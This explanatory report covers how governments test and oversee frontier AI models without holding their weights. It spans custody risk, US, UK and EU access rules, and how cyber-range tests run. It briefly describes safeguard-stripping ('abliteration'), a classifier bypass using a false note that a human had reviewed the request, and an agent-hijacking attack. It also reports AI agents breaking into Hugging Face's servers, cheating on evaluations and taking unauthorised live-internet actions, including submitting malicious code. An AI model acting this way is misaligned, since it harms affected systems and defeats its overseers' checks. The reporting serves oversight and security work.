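# Government testing and oversight of frontier AI models without custody of the weights

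## Weights, custody and what governments want from a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments test these models for dangerous abilities and buy them for defence and intelligence work. In June 2026, the US government also ordered a developer to cut off access to two of them. A government could try to do all this with its own copy of the model, but each additional copy gives thieves another place to steal it from. Developers and governments have therefore also worked out arrangements that leave the copy where it is: tests over a network connection, inspectors on the developer's premises, and models that the vendor runs on classified networks. Whether such an arrangement is enough depends on what the government wants from the model and what counts as holding it.

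### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model has learned. A much smaller body of information, the architecture, specifies how to combine those numbers with an input to produce an output. Most of the model's value lies in the weights, because they are the product of the data, computing and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model at that time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). Someone who steals the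 weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A model's weights are a file, which for some frontier models in 2024 was a terabyte or larger. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast the weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine what its researchers know in the same way.

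Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner of a model may not notice that someone has stolen its weights. The owner also can't delete a copy on someone else's disks. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers also lose control of weights they publish deliberately. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of that class stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The absence of a publicly reported theft is therefore weak evidence that a set of weights is secure.

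Most users never have the file containing the weights. They use the model through an interface (often called an API, for application programming interface), which sends their inputs to someone else's computers and returns the outputs. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in comments to CBS News, saying that some companies control how you deal with the helper while others let you take it home. A company that doesn't release the weights can log requests, ban an account or withdraw the model.

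A developer that keeps custody of the weights can keep its safeguards in force. Safeguards are the training and the filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. The filters, called classifiers, are separate models that screen inputs and outputs, and someone who holds the weights can choose not to run them. Refusals are trained into the weights, but a holder can remove them by training the model further or by "abliteration", a technique for stripping out safety constraints. Cappos called the safeguards on models that developers release for anyone to download "effectively meaningless". The same methods work equally well on stolen weights or on weights that a developer has handed to a ministry.

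Removing a model's safeguards is sometimes legitimate. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used downloadable models for part of the investigation because the guardrails on Anthropic's closed models had misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack. A government's cyber defenders could have the same problem.

### Custody

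A party has custody of a model if it can obtain the weights in usable, unencrypted form (the plaintext weights), whether or not it is entitled to them. The custodian set is every organisation, person and computer system that can do so.

Custody is defined by ability because an intruder who takes over an account can do whatever the account allows, regardless of what its owner promised. A hosting company whose administrators could read the weights out of a server's memory therefore has custody, even if its contract forbids them to look. A warehouse that stores an encrypted copy but cannot get the key does not have custody. A government that acquired legal title to a model but never received the file would own the model without having custody of it.

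This test tends to identify custodians who don't appear on an organisation chart. RAND's interviewees described "break glass" access, which lets certain people in operations, legal or law-enforcement liaison roles reach every encryption key in an emergency or for compliance. These people bypass most of the defences that apply to everyone else, and RAND noted that some of them are not technically minded, which makes them easier targets. Software can also give people custody without anyone noticing, since anyone who can repeatedly run a tool that reads out a single weight can extract the whole model. Key-splitting schemes, by contrast, prevent any single holder from unlocking the weights alone.

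Read literally, the definition would make an intelligence agency able to break into a developer a custodian of every model it could steal. It is more useful to limit the term to parties whose position already gives them the means, such as keys, administrator rights or physical control of the machine, and to treat the agency as a threat.

Custody is easily confused with access, oversight and use. Access is the ability to interact with the model, from typing questions to examining part of its internal workings. Oversight is the authority to inspect, demand information or give orders. Use is applying the model to one's own tasks. None of the three requires custody or necessarily comes with it. Someone who steals the weights, for example, has custody but no oversight authority.

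### Four demands

In June 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that Washington wanted Meta to share its models for review. "Share" could mean providing a login to a test interface or delivering a file containing the weights, and the two have very different security consequences. Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating four things a government may want: to know what a model can do, to verify what its developer says, to use the model, and to control whether it runs.

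Governments learn what a model can do by testing it, for example on whether it can find flaws in widely used software or help a novice with a biological weapon. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, said that it had agreed in August 2024 to let what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's tester of frontier models, examine its models for dangerous capabilities before and after public release. Such agreements provide information about a model's behaviour, but they do not by themselves settle any questions about the company.

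Verification does concern the company, because a developer may make claims that a test of capability alone cannot establish: that it guards its servers well, that its filters catch most misuse, or that the model it submitted for testing is the one its customers receive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves. They propose that independent auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. Very little of this requires taking away a copy of the weights. The obstacle is that the upper two of their four levels of assurance, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception, are in their judgement not yet feasible either technically or organisationally.

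A government that wants to use a model needs it to work on demand, on secret data and for purposes the vendor may dislike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Department of Defense in July 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic and the department were openly disputing Anthropic's request to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Courts have since struck down one of the designations and upheld the other. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the government's complaint most bluntly when he testified, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, that Anthropic's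 head should not have sole decision-making power over what the department does. This worry about dependence is the most serious reason for a government to want its own copy of the weights, and better testing would not relieve it.

Control means deciding whether a model runs and for whom. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The Congressional Research Service records that the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026)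 describes the administration's wider framework, still unpublished in mid-October, as a de facto licensing system.

The June order took effect without the government holding the weights, because the company that received the letter could switch the models off. A government copy would not have helped, since possessing one copy does not stop another from running. Extra custodians make this kind of control harder, because an order to switch off has to reach and bind each of them.

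### Why the number of custodians matters

The first stolen copy is as good as the original, so what counts is the chance that at least one custodian loses the weights. Suppose that custodian *i* loses them in a given year with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the losses are independent of one another. All *n* custodians get through the year safely with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and therefore

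P(at least one loss) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If three custodians each have an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Adding two custodians at 5% each raises it to 1 − 0.98³ × 0.95², or about 15.1%. Over three years at the same yearly risks, the chance of a loss would be about 17% with three custodians and about 39% with all five. The increase depends on how secure the new custodians are as well as how many are added. If both had matched the original 2%, the yearly figure would have been 9.6%.

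These percentages are illustrative. They make the arithmetic visible and estimate no real organisation's security.

Independence is the weakest of the assumptions, because custodians buy the same hardware and run the same software. RAND cited OpenSSL, a program that protects a large share of internet traffic. Researchers had reported 21 high-severity flaws in it over nine years, and a capable state may know of several such flaws before anyone publishes them. If one shared flaw has a 1% chance each year of exposing all five copies at once, and each custodian's total risk stays the same, the chance of at least one loss falls from 15.1% to about 11.6%, because some of the losses now coincide. The chance that all five lose the weights in the same year rises from roughly two in a hundred million to just over 1%. If the risks were completely correlated, the chance of any loss would be 5%, the same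 as the weakest custodian's.

That fall in the combined risk offers little reassurance, because the calculation holds each custodian's risk fixed, whereas a patient attacker looks for the least secure custodian and concentrates on it. If the attacker stops after getting one copy, so that no two custodians ever lose the weights in the same year, the five risks add up to 16%. Depending on the correlation, the combined risk can be anywhere between 5% and 16%, and throughout that range, adding a custodian with weaker security than the rest increases it. RAND likewise noted that a thief can still steal a comprehensively defended developer's weights if a less secure copy exists somewhere else.

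### What RAND advised, and what developers disclose

RAND drew its 2024 advice largely from interviews with some thirty experts from government, industry and the AI companies. Its urgent recommendations included centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people authorised to access them, and hardening the interfaces through which staff work with them. It set out five security levels, each with a benchmark system designed to stop a stronger class of attacker. Level three, aimed at criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, allowed no more than 20 people to copy the weights and 50 to work on them directly, inside a network cut off from the outside world. Another 100 people could run any code on the weights, provided that a limit on outgoing data kept them from extracting the model. One example in the study capped output at 400 kilobytes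 an hour, a rate at which a terabyte would take about 285 years to extract. Several people, including a senior executive, had to approve each authorised copy, and no third-party service was to have access to the weights.

The limits on how many people may have access to the weights are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thought restricted interfaces could ease much of the conflict, since researchers who can run experiments but cannot read out the weights need not count against the limit in the same way. The experts also disagreed about the top security levels, which are meant for attacks by leading states. A few believed that level three would hold against anyone, while others believed that no system could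 seriously hinder the most capable intelligence services. RAND considered level five out of reach in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from the national-security community to reach it. A government that takes custody to protect a model may therefore bring skills the developer lacks, but it also adds a custodian unless the developer gives up its own copy.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far developers have followed this advice. In 2024 RAND wrote that frontier companies had not yet comprehensively implemented its urgent recommendations. Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the related problem of protecting research know-how, said only that most frontier developers "might" already be taking the lower-level measures. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders, including policymakers, still had little visibility into how companies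 build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. A government deciding whether to take custody of weights therefore does not reliably know how many others already have it.

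## The agreements and laws that give governments access

Governments see frontier models before release mostly because developers agree to show them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's tester, and its American counterpart CAISI both work under agreements that developers are free to decline. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second voluntary process in the United States for models with advanced cyber abilities. The European Union can compel access under Article 92 of its AI Act, and members of Congress have proposed compulsory schemes. Of the instruments in the table, only the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, lists model weights among what a developer would have to provide.

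| Instrument | What the developer provides | Who receives it | For how long | Voluntary? | Are weights mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's arrangements with developers | Models to test, usually before release | UK AISI | No public term | Yes | Testing terms not public |
| US agreements of August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, since renegotiated | Access to major new models before and after release | CAISI | No public term | Yes | Not in the public summary |
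| CAISI agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models to test before and after release, often with weakened safeguards | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | No public term | Yes | Not in the announcement |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | "Access" to covered frontier models | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Yes, except for the designation itself | No |
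| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access through interfaces or other technical means, including source code | The European Commission or experts it appoints | No fixed limit | No | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Materials on request, including code, training data and weights | US Department of Energy | No fixed limit | No | Yes |

### Agreements with the British and American testers

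UK AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, tests the models that developers choose to give it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a September 2026 letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that it "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". The testing terms are not public. The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but they are broad statements of cooperation without legal force. They don't specify how long the institute may work with a model or on whose computers the model runs.

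The American agreements began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Meta was not among these companies, and a month later the US government was reportedly pressing it to share its models.

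By the day of the announcement, before the three new agreements took effect, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part and report their findings through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes to address the national-security risks of AI.

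NIST also announced that the agreements support testing in classified environments. A tester on a classified machine can reach a model only if someone installs the weights inside the classified system or if that system has an approved connection to the computers where the developer runs the model. Installing the weights may add a custodian, but using a connection doesn't require one. The announcement doesn't specify either route or mention weights.

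Since June the public has learned less about what CAISI finds. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies implement the new executive order. The reported pause did not stop the testing, but it removes one way for outsiders, including allied governments, to judge whether access without custody produces useful results.

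### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA in charge of pre-release access. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST and doesn't mention CAISI. The three lead agencies had 60 days to complete two tasks.

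Their first task was to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's Director makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The test considers only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had little skill at hacking.

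The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can use the framework to ask whether a model under development counts as covered. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A final clause provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

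The order's 30 days of government access come before a model's release to *other trusted partners*, an early and limited release that precedes the public one. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a preview before public release. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

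The order uses the word "access" throughout and never mentions weights. Access that ends after 30 days suggests a login or a supervised test, because a developer can shut off a login but can't recall a file. The insider-risk terms are compatible with either this kind of access or a copy of the weights, since a government employee could misuse an account on an unsafeguarded model or steal its weights. The wording allows a developer to hand over a copy of the weights but does not require it to.

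Even without the weights, the government would accumulate sensitive material. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies may face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of adversarial tests. It warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Setting the threshold and applying it

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected on the day of the signing that the voluntary part starts too late. The NSA first designates a model using a benchmark that its developer can neither see nor contest. The developer can then refuse to provide access, but Koopman wrote that it cannot refuse the designation.

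The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's Director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert positioned to catch a mistake. The order requires three agencies to develop the benchmark jointly and the Director to consult several officials before making a determination, but consultation gives none of them a veto, so the criticism largely holds. The lack of outside checks also matters for custody, because an agency whose measurements nobody can check may ask for deeper access when a better test would have been enough.

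As a remedy, the federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and depend on government sponsors, rather than the developers, for money. The federation counts their existing ties to the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but those ties and the government funding would make it harder for them to resist pressure from the NSA than from a developer.

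Officials who defended the scheme to the press addressed separate complaints about its length and its secrecy. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, since a published cyber benchmark would help developers train to it and could show adversaries which attacks the NSA fears. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but argues that the threshold for review need not. Export-control rules have for decades published simple cut-offs, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. She wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether a review will follow. The simplest cut-off for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a company knows in advance, but techniques applied after the main training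 run can add dangerous abilities with little further computing. Companies could therefore use a published cut-off to predict when to expect a review, but it would not replace the NSA's test.

### The framework that only participants can read

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework by its deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected to see the framework because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official replied that the government would not "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

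A day later officials went through the text with industry staff. Three sources told Axios that there was no plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same on 13 October.

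The government was supposed to use the framework to spell out the cybersecurity, insider-risk and use terms that the order only names. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't answer the main custody question for the United States, which is whether those terms require a model to stay on the developer's servers or allow an agency to store a copy.

It is also unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Section 3 contains no exemption for them. Sources told Axios that the August meeting touched on open-source models but gave no details, and in October Conner still listed the range of covered models among the open questions. Excluding open-weight models would make the scheme weakest where review before release matters most, since nobody can recall published weights. After release, government testers can download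 the weights themselves, so custody is no longer an issue.

### How voluntary the American scheme is

Developers can legally refuse to hand over their models. De Mooy writes that the government has no statutory authority to force them to do so through the framework, unless it turns to something like the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. An analysis in Just Security similarly concludes that courts would quickly stop preclearance unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

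Refusing may still hurt a company. Conner argues this at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, citing events within weeks of the signing. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

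No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, so the claim of coercion rests on the timing and on what the company could see happening to a competitor. This evidence is enough to doubt that consent is entirely free. The order does not mention weights, but that gives developers only limited protection, because an administration that can get a launch delayed by asking could ask for a copy of a model in the same way. The clause against mandatory licensing would not clearly prevent such a request.

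The time limits are not firm either. De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension and what happens when the period ends. She proposes that a developer then be free to release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

### Which allied tester goes first

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new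 AI models* repeats Politico's quote from a senior US official: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

UK AISI had already gone without access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. According to de Zoete's letter, the company explained that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British testers did get access to GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Either US agencies finished with Astra early enough to leave the British time, or the official overstated how consistently the American policy applied to frontier models.

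The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. But Trump's representatives had not immediately responded to questions, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

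Executive Order 14409 could produce the same sequence without any separate request. If an allied government counts as a "trusted partner", participating developers would show the model to the US government for up to 30 days before sharing it with that ally. In August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify. In October, Conner's open questions still included whether the framework rules out sharing models with them.

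American export law also doesn't clearly distinguish between sending weights to London and letting a British tester query a model in California, although only the first would give Britain custody of them. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden-era rule would have created a control category covering model weights, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The regulations therefore have no specific entry that would separate the two cases.

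In September, UK AISI needed the newest Claude model. A copy of an earlier model held in Britain would not have helped, because custody of one model gives no right to the next. A legal right to test, or a developer based in Britain, would have addressed the problem more directly.

### Compulsory access in Europe and in Congress

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models within the Act's scope. It may do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if requests for information have not been enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Providers that refuse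 can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights, and source code can't replace them, because someone with only the code would have to pay to train the model again. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes delivery of a copy, and a provider could answer that the phrase covers access to a model, not possession of it. The provider's reading seems better, because the article's list begins with interfaces and the Act elsewhere limits authorities to data they strictly need. The European power also differs from the American arrangements in its timing. The Commission can use it in response to a compliance problem or a suspected risk, but isn't guaranteed a look at every model before release.

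The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The White House accord signed by six companies relies on outside auditors, whom the companies agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Several bills would go further. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, describes the newer FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems he raises, including when a president may restrict a model and how courts could review the decision.

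The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Energy Secretary the materials needed to run the programme, which could include the underlying code, the training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

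The bill would therefore let the government compel developers to deliver weights, though it would not require every developer to deliver them automatically. Because the bill uses the word "necessary", a Secretary satisfied with tests through an interface would never have to ask for a copy. A developer could also argue that inspection on its own servers meets the duty to provide. If the Secretary did insist on copies, the Department of Energy would also hold the weights of every developer above the computing threshold, and one successful intrusion there could expose models from several competing companies at once.

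## How a pre-deployment test through an interface works

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that governments and other outsiders who test a model through an interface often get only "black-box" access, meaning they see the model's inputs and outputs but none of its internal values. UK AISI has published the design and results of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, so outsiders can follow most stages of those tests.

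### Setting up the test

The developer opens an account that gives the testers access to a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during or after training. The developer chooses the checkpoint and knows how it was trained. The testers rely on what the developer tells them, which Charnock and colleagues describe as limited and often impossible to verify. The account may also have special settings. For example, UK AISI normally runs its cyber tests with the developer's classifiers switched off, so that they don't block something the model could have done.

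The testers build everything around the model on their own machines. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on a set of cyber tests from that July, describes virtual machines that isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. A small program connects the model to the tools. It sends the model a description of the goal, and the model replies with a command, such as one to scan a network. The program runs the command on the testers' machines and sends back the result. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its computing budget, which testers count in tokens.

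The testers see the model's replies and everything that happens on their own machines. The developer's servers receive every message the testers' program sends, including the goal it was given and the output of its tools. An ordinary server needs these messages in readable form to run the model on them, so the developer can usually see the government's test questions. An agreement may forbid the developer's staff to look, but the testers would have to trust the company to comply. Hiding the questions from whoever runs the servers requires something like a secure enclave.

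A joint project in 2025 shows that developers' systems process what testers type. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI's attempts to get past the company's biological safeguards triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had to disable its account-banning system so the testers could continue.

This visibility is especially awkward for a government tester. UK AISI argued in October 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their evaluations, but a task built on such information may disclose it to the developer. A developer that kept the questions could also train its next model on them, and a good score would then mean little. The developer does not automatically learn the answer key, the scoring rules or its competitors' results, though.

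### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's main test for Mythos Preview was "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network, which takes 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones. Along the way, the model surveys the network, exploits weaknesses, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and works out how unfamiliar software operates. In the original version of the test, the agent could use Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools. Because a long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, the software condensed earlier parts of the record during the run.

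AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. The institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the institute warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

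The institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as reliable on The Last Ones. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing the range on each attempt, two sets of ten would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

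The two results also raise doubts about which version the pre-deployment test examined. UK AISI called its April test "pre-deployment". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, and says Anthropic released the latter to participants in Project Glasswing, the model's limited release. If UK AISI's first test used the early checkpoint, as the sequence of its reports suggests, its pre-deployment figures understated the capabilities of the model the first outside users received. Testers need a way to check that the developer deploys the model they tested.

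UK AISI noted limits on what these successes showed. Its staff had explicitly directed the model to attack and had given it access to the network, so the test didn't cover breaking in from outside. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. It planned new ranges with monitoring and active defences.

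### Scoring the transcripts

Software can count how many steps an agent completed, but someone has to check how it completed them, because a model that reaches the goal through an unintended shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore read the transcripts, which record the model's messages, its commands and their results.

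Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test itself. In late July 2026, the institute compared an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Testers could have learned little about the model from a failure in one of those runs. The institute reviewed all the runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, after a security alert led staff to malicious code that one agent had submitted to a real public software project. The review found that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in ten runs.

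The transcripts may also lack the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Charnock and colleagues found that testers only sometimes get this reasoning, which helps them tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or performing below its ability. A developer that logs the traffic can reconstruct most of the transcript and may also have the reasoning, in which case it has a fuller record of the model's behaviour than the government does.

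### What happens to the findings

Testers report what they find to the developer, which can then fix it. In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and it then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

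CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. They later combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted instructions take over the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

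Early access helped only indirectly here, since CAISI found the flaws after the product's release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and UK AISI examined several versions of the company's classifiers before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after deployment. In one case, they got past a classifier completely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of fixing the single fault.

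These details come from the two companies, which have an interest in showing that the partnerships work. The government bodies confirmed the work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the specifics, as does AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the testers found flaws and that the developers responded, but they can't tell which findings the developers left out or were slow to fix.

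UK AISI published more about Mythos Preview in its April and May posts, including the scores, the number of attempts and the token budget. Publishing the tasks would have spoiled them as tests of later models.

### How long testers get

The developer can close the account when the agreed period ends. The testers keep their transcripts, but they can't rerun a task or follow up an odd result. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication requires continued access to the same version of a model, even after a newer one has replaced it.

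Test periods have often been short. Charnock and colleagues write that UK AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they give one week for both that model and Claude Sonnet 4. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outside evaluators more than that.

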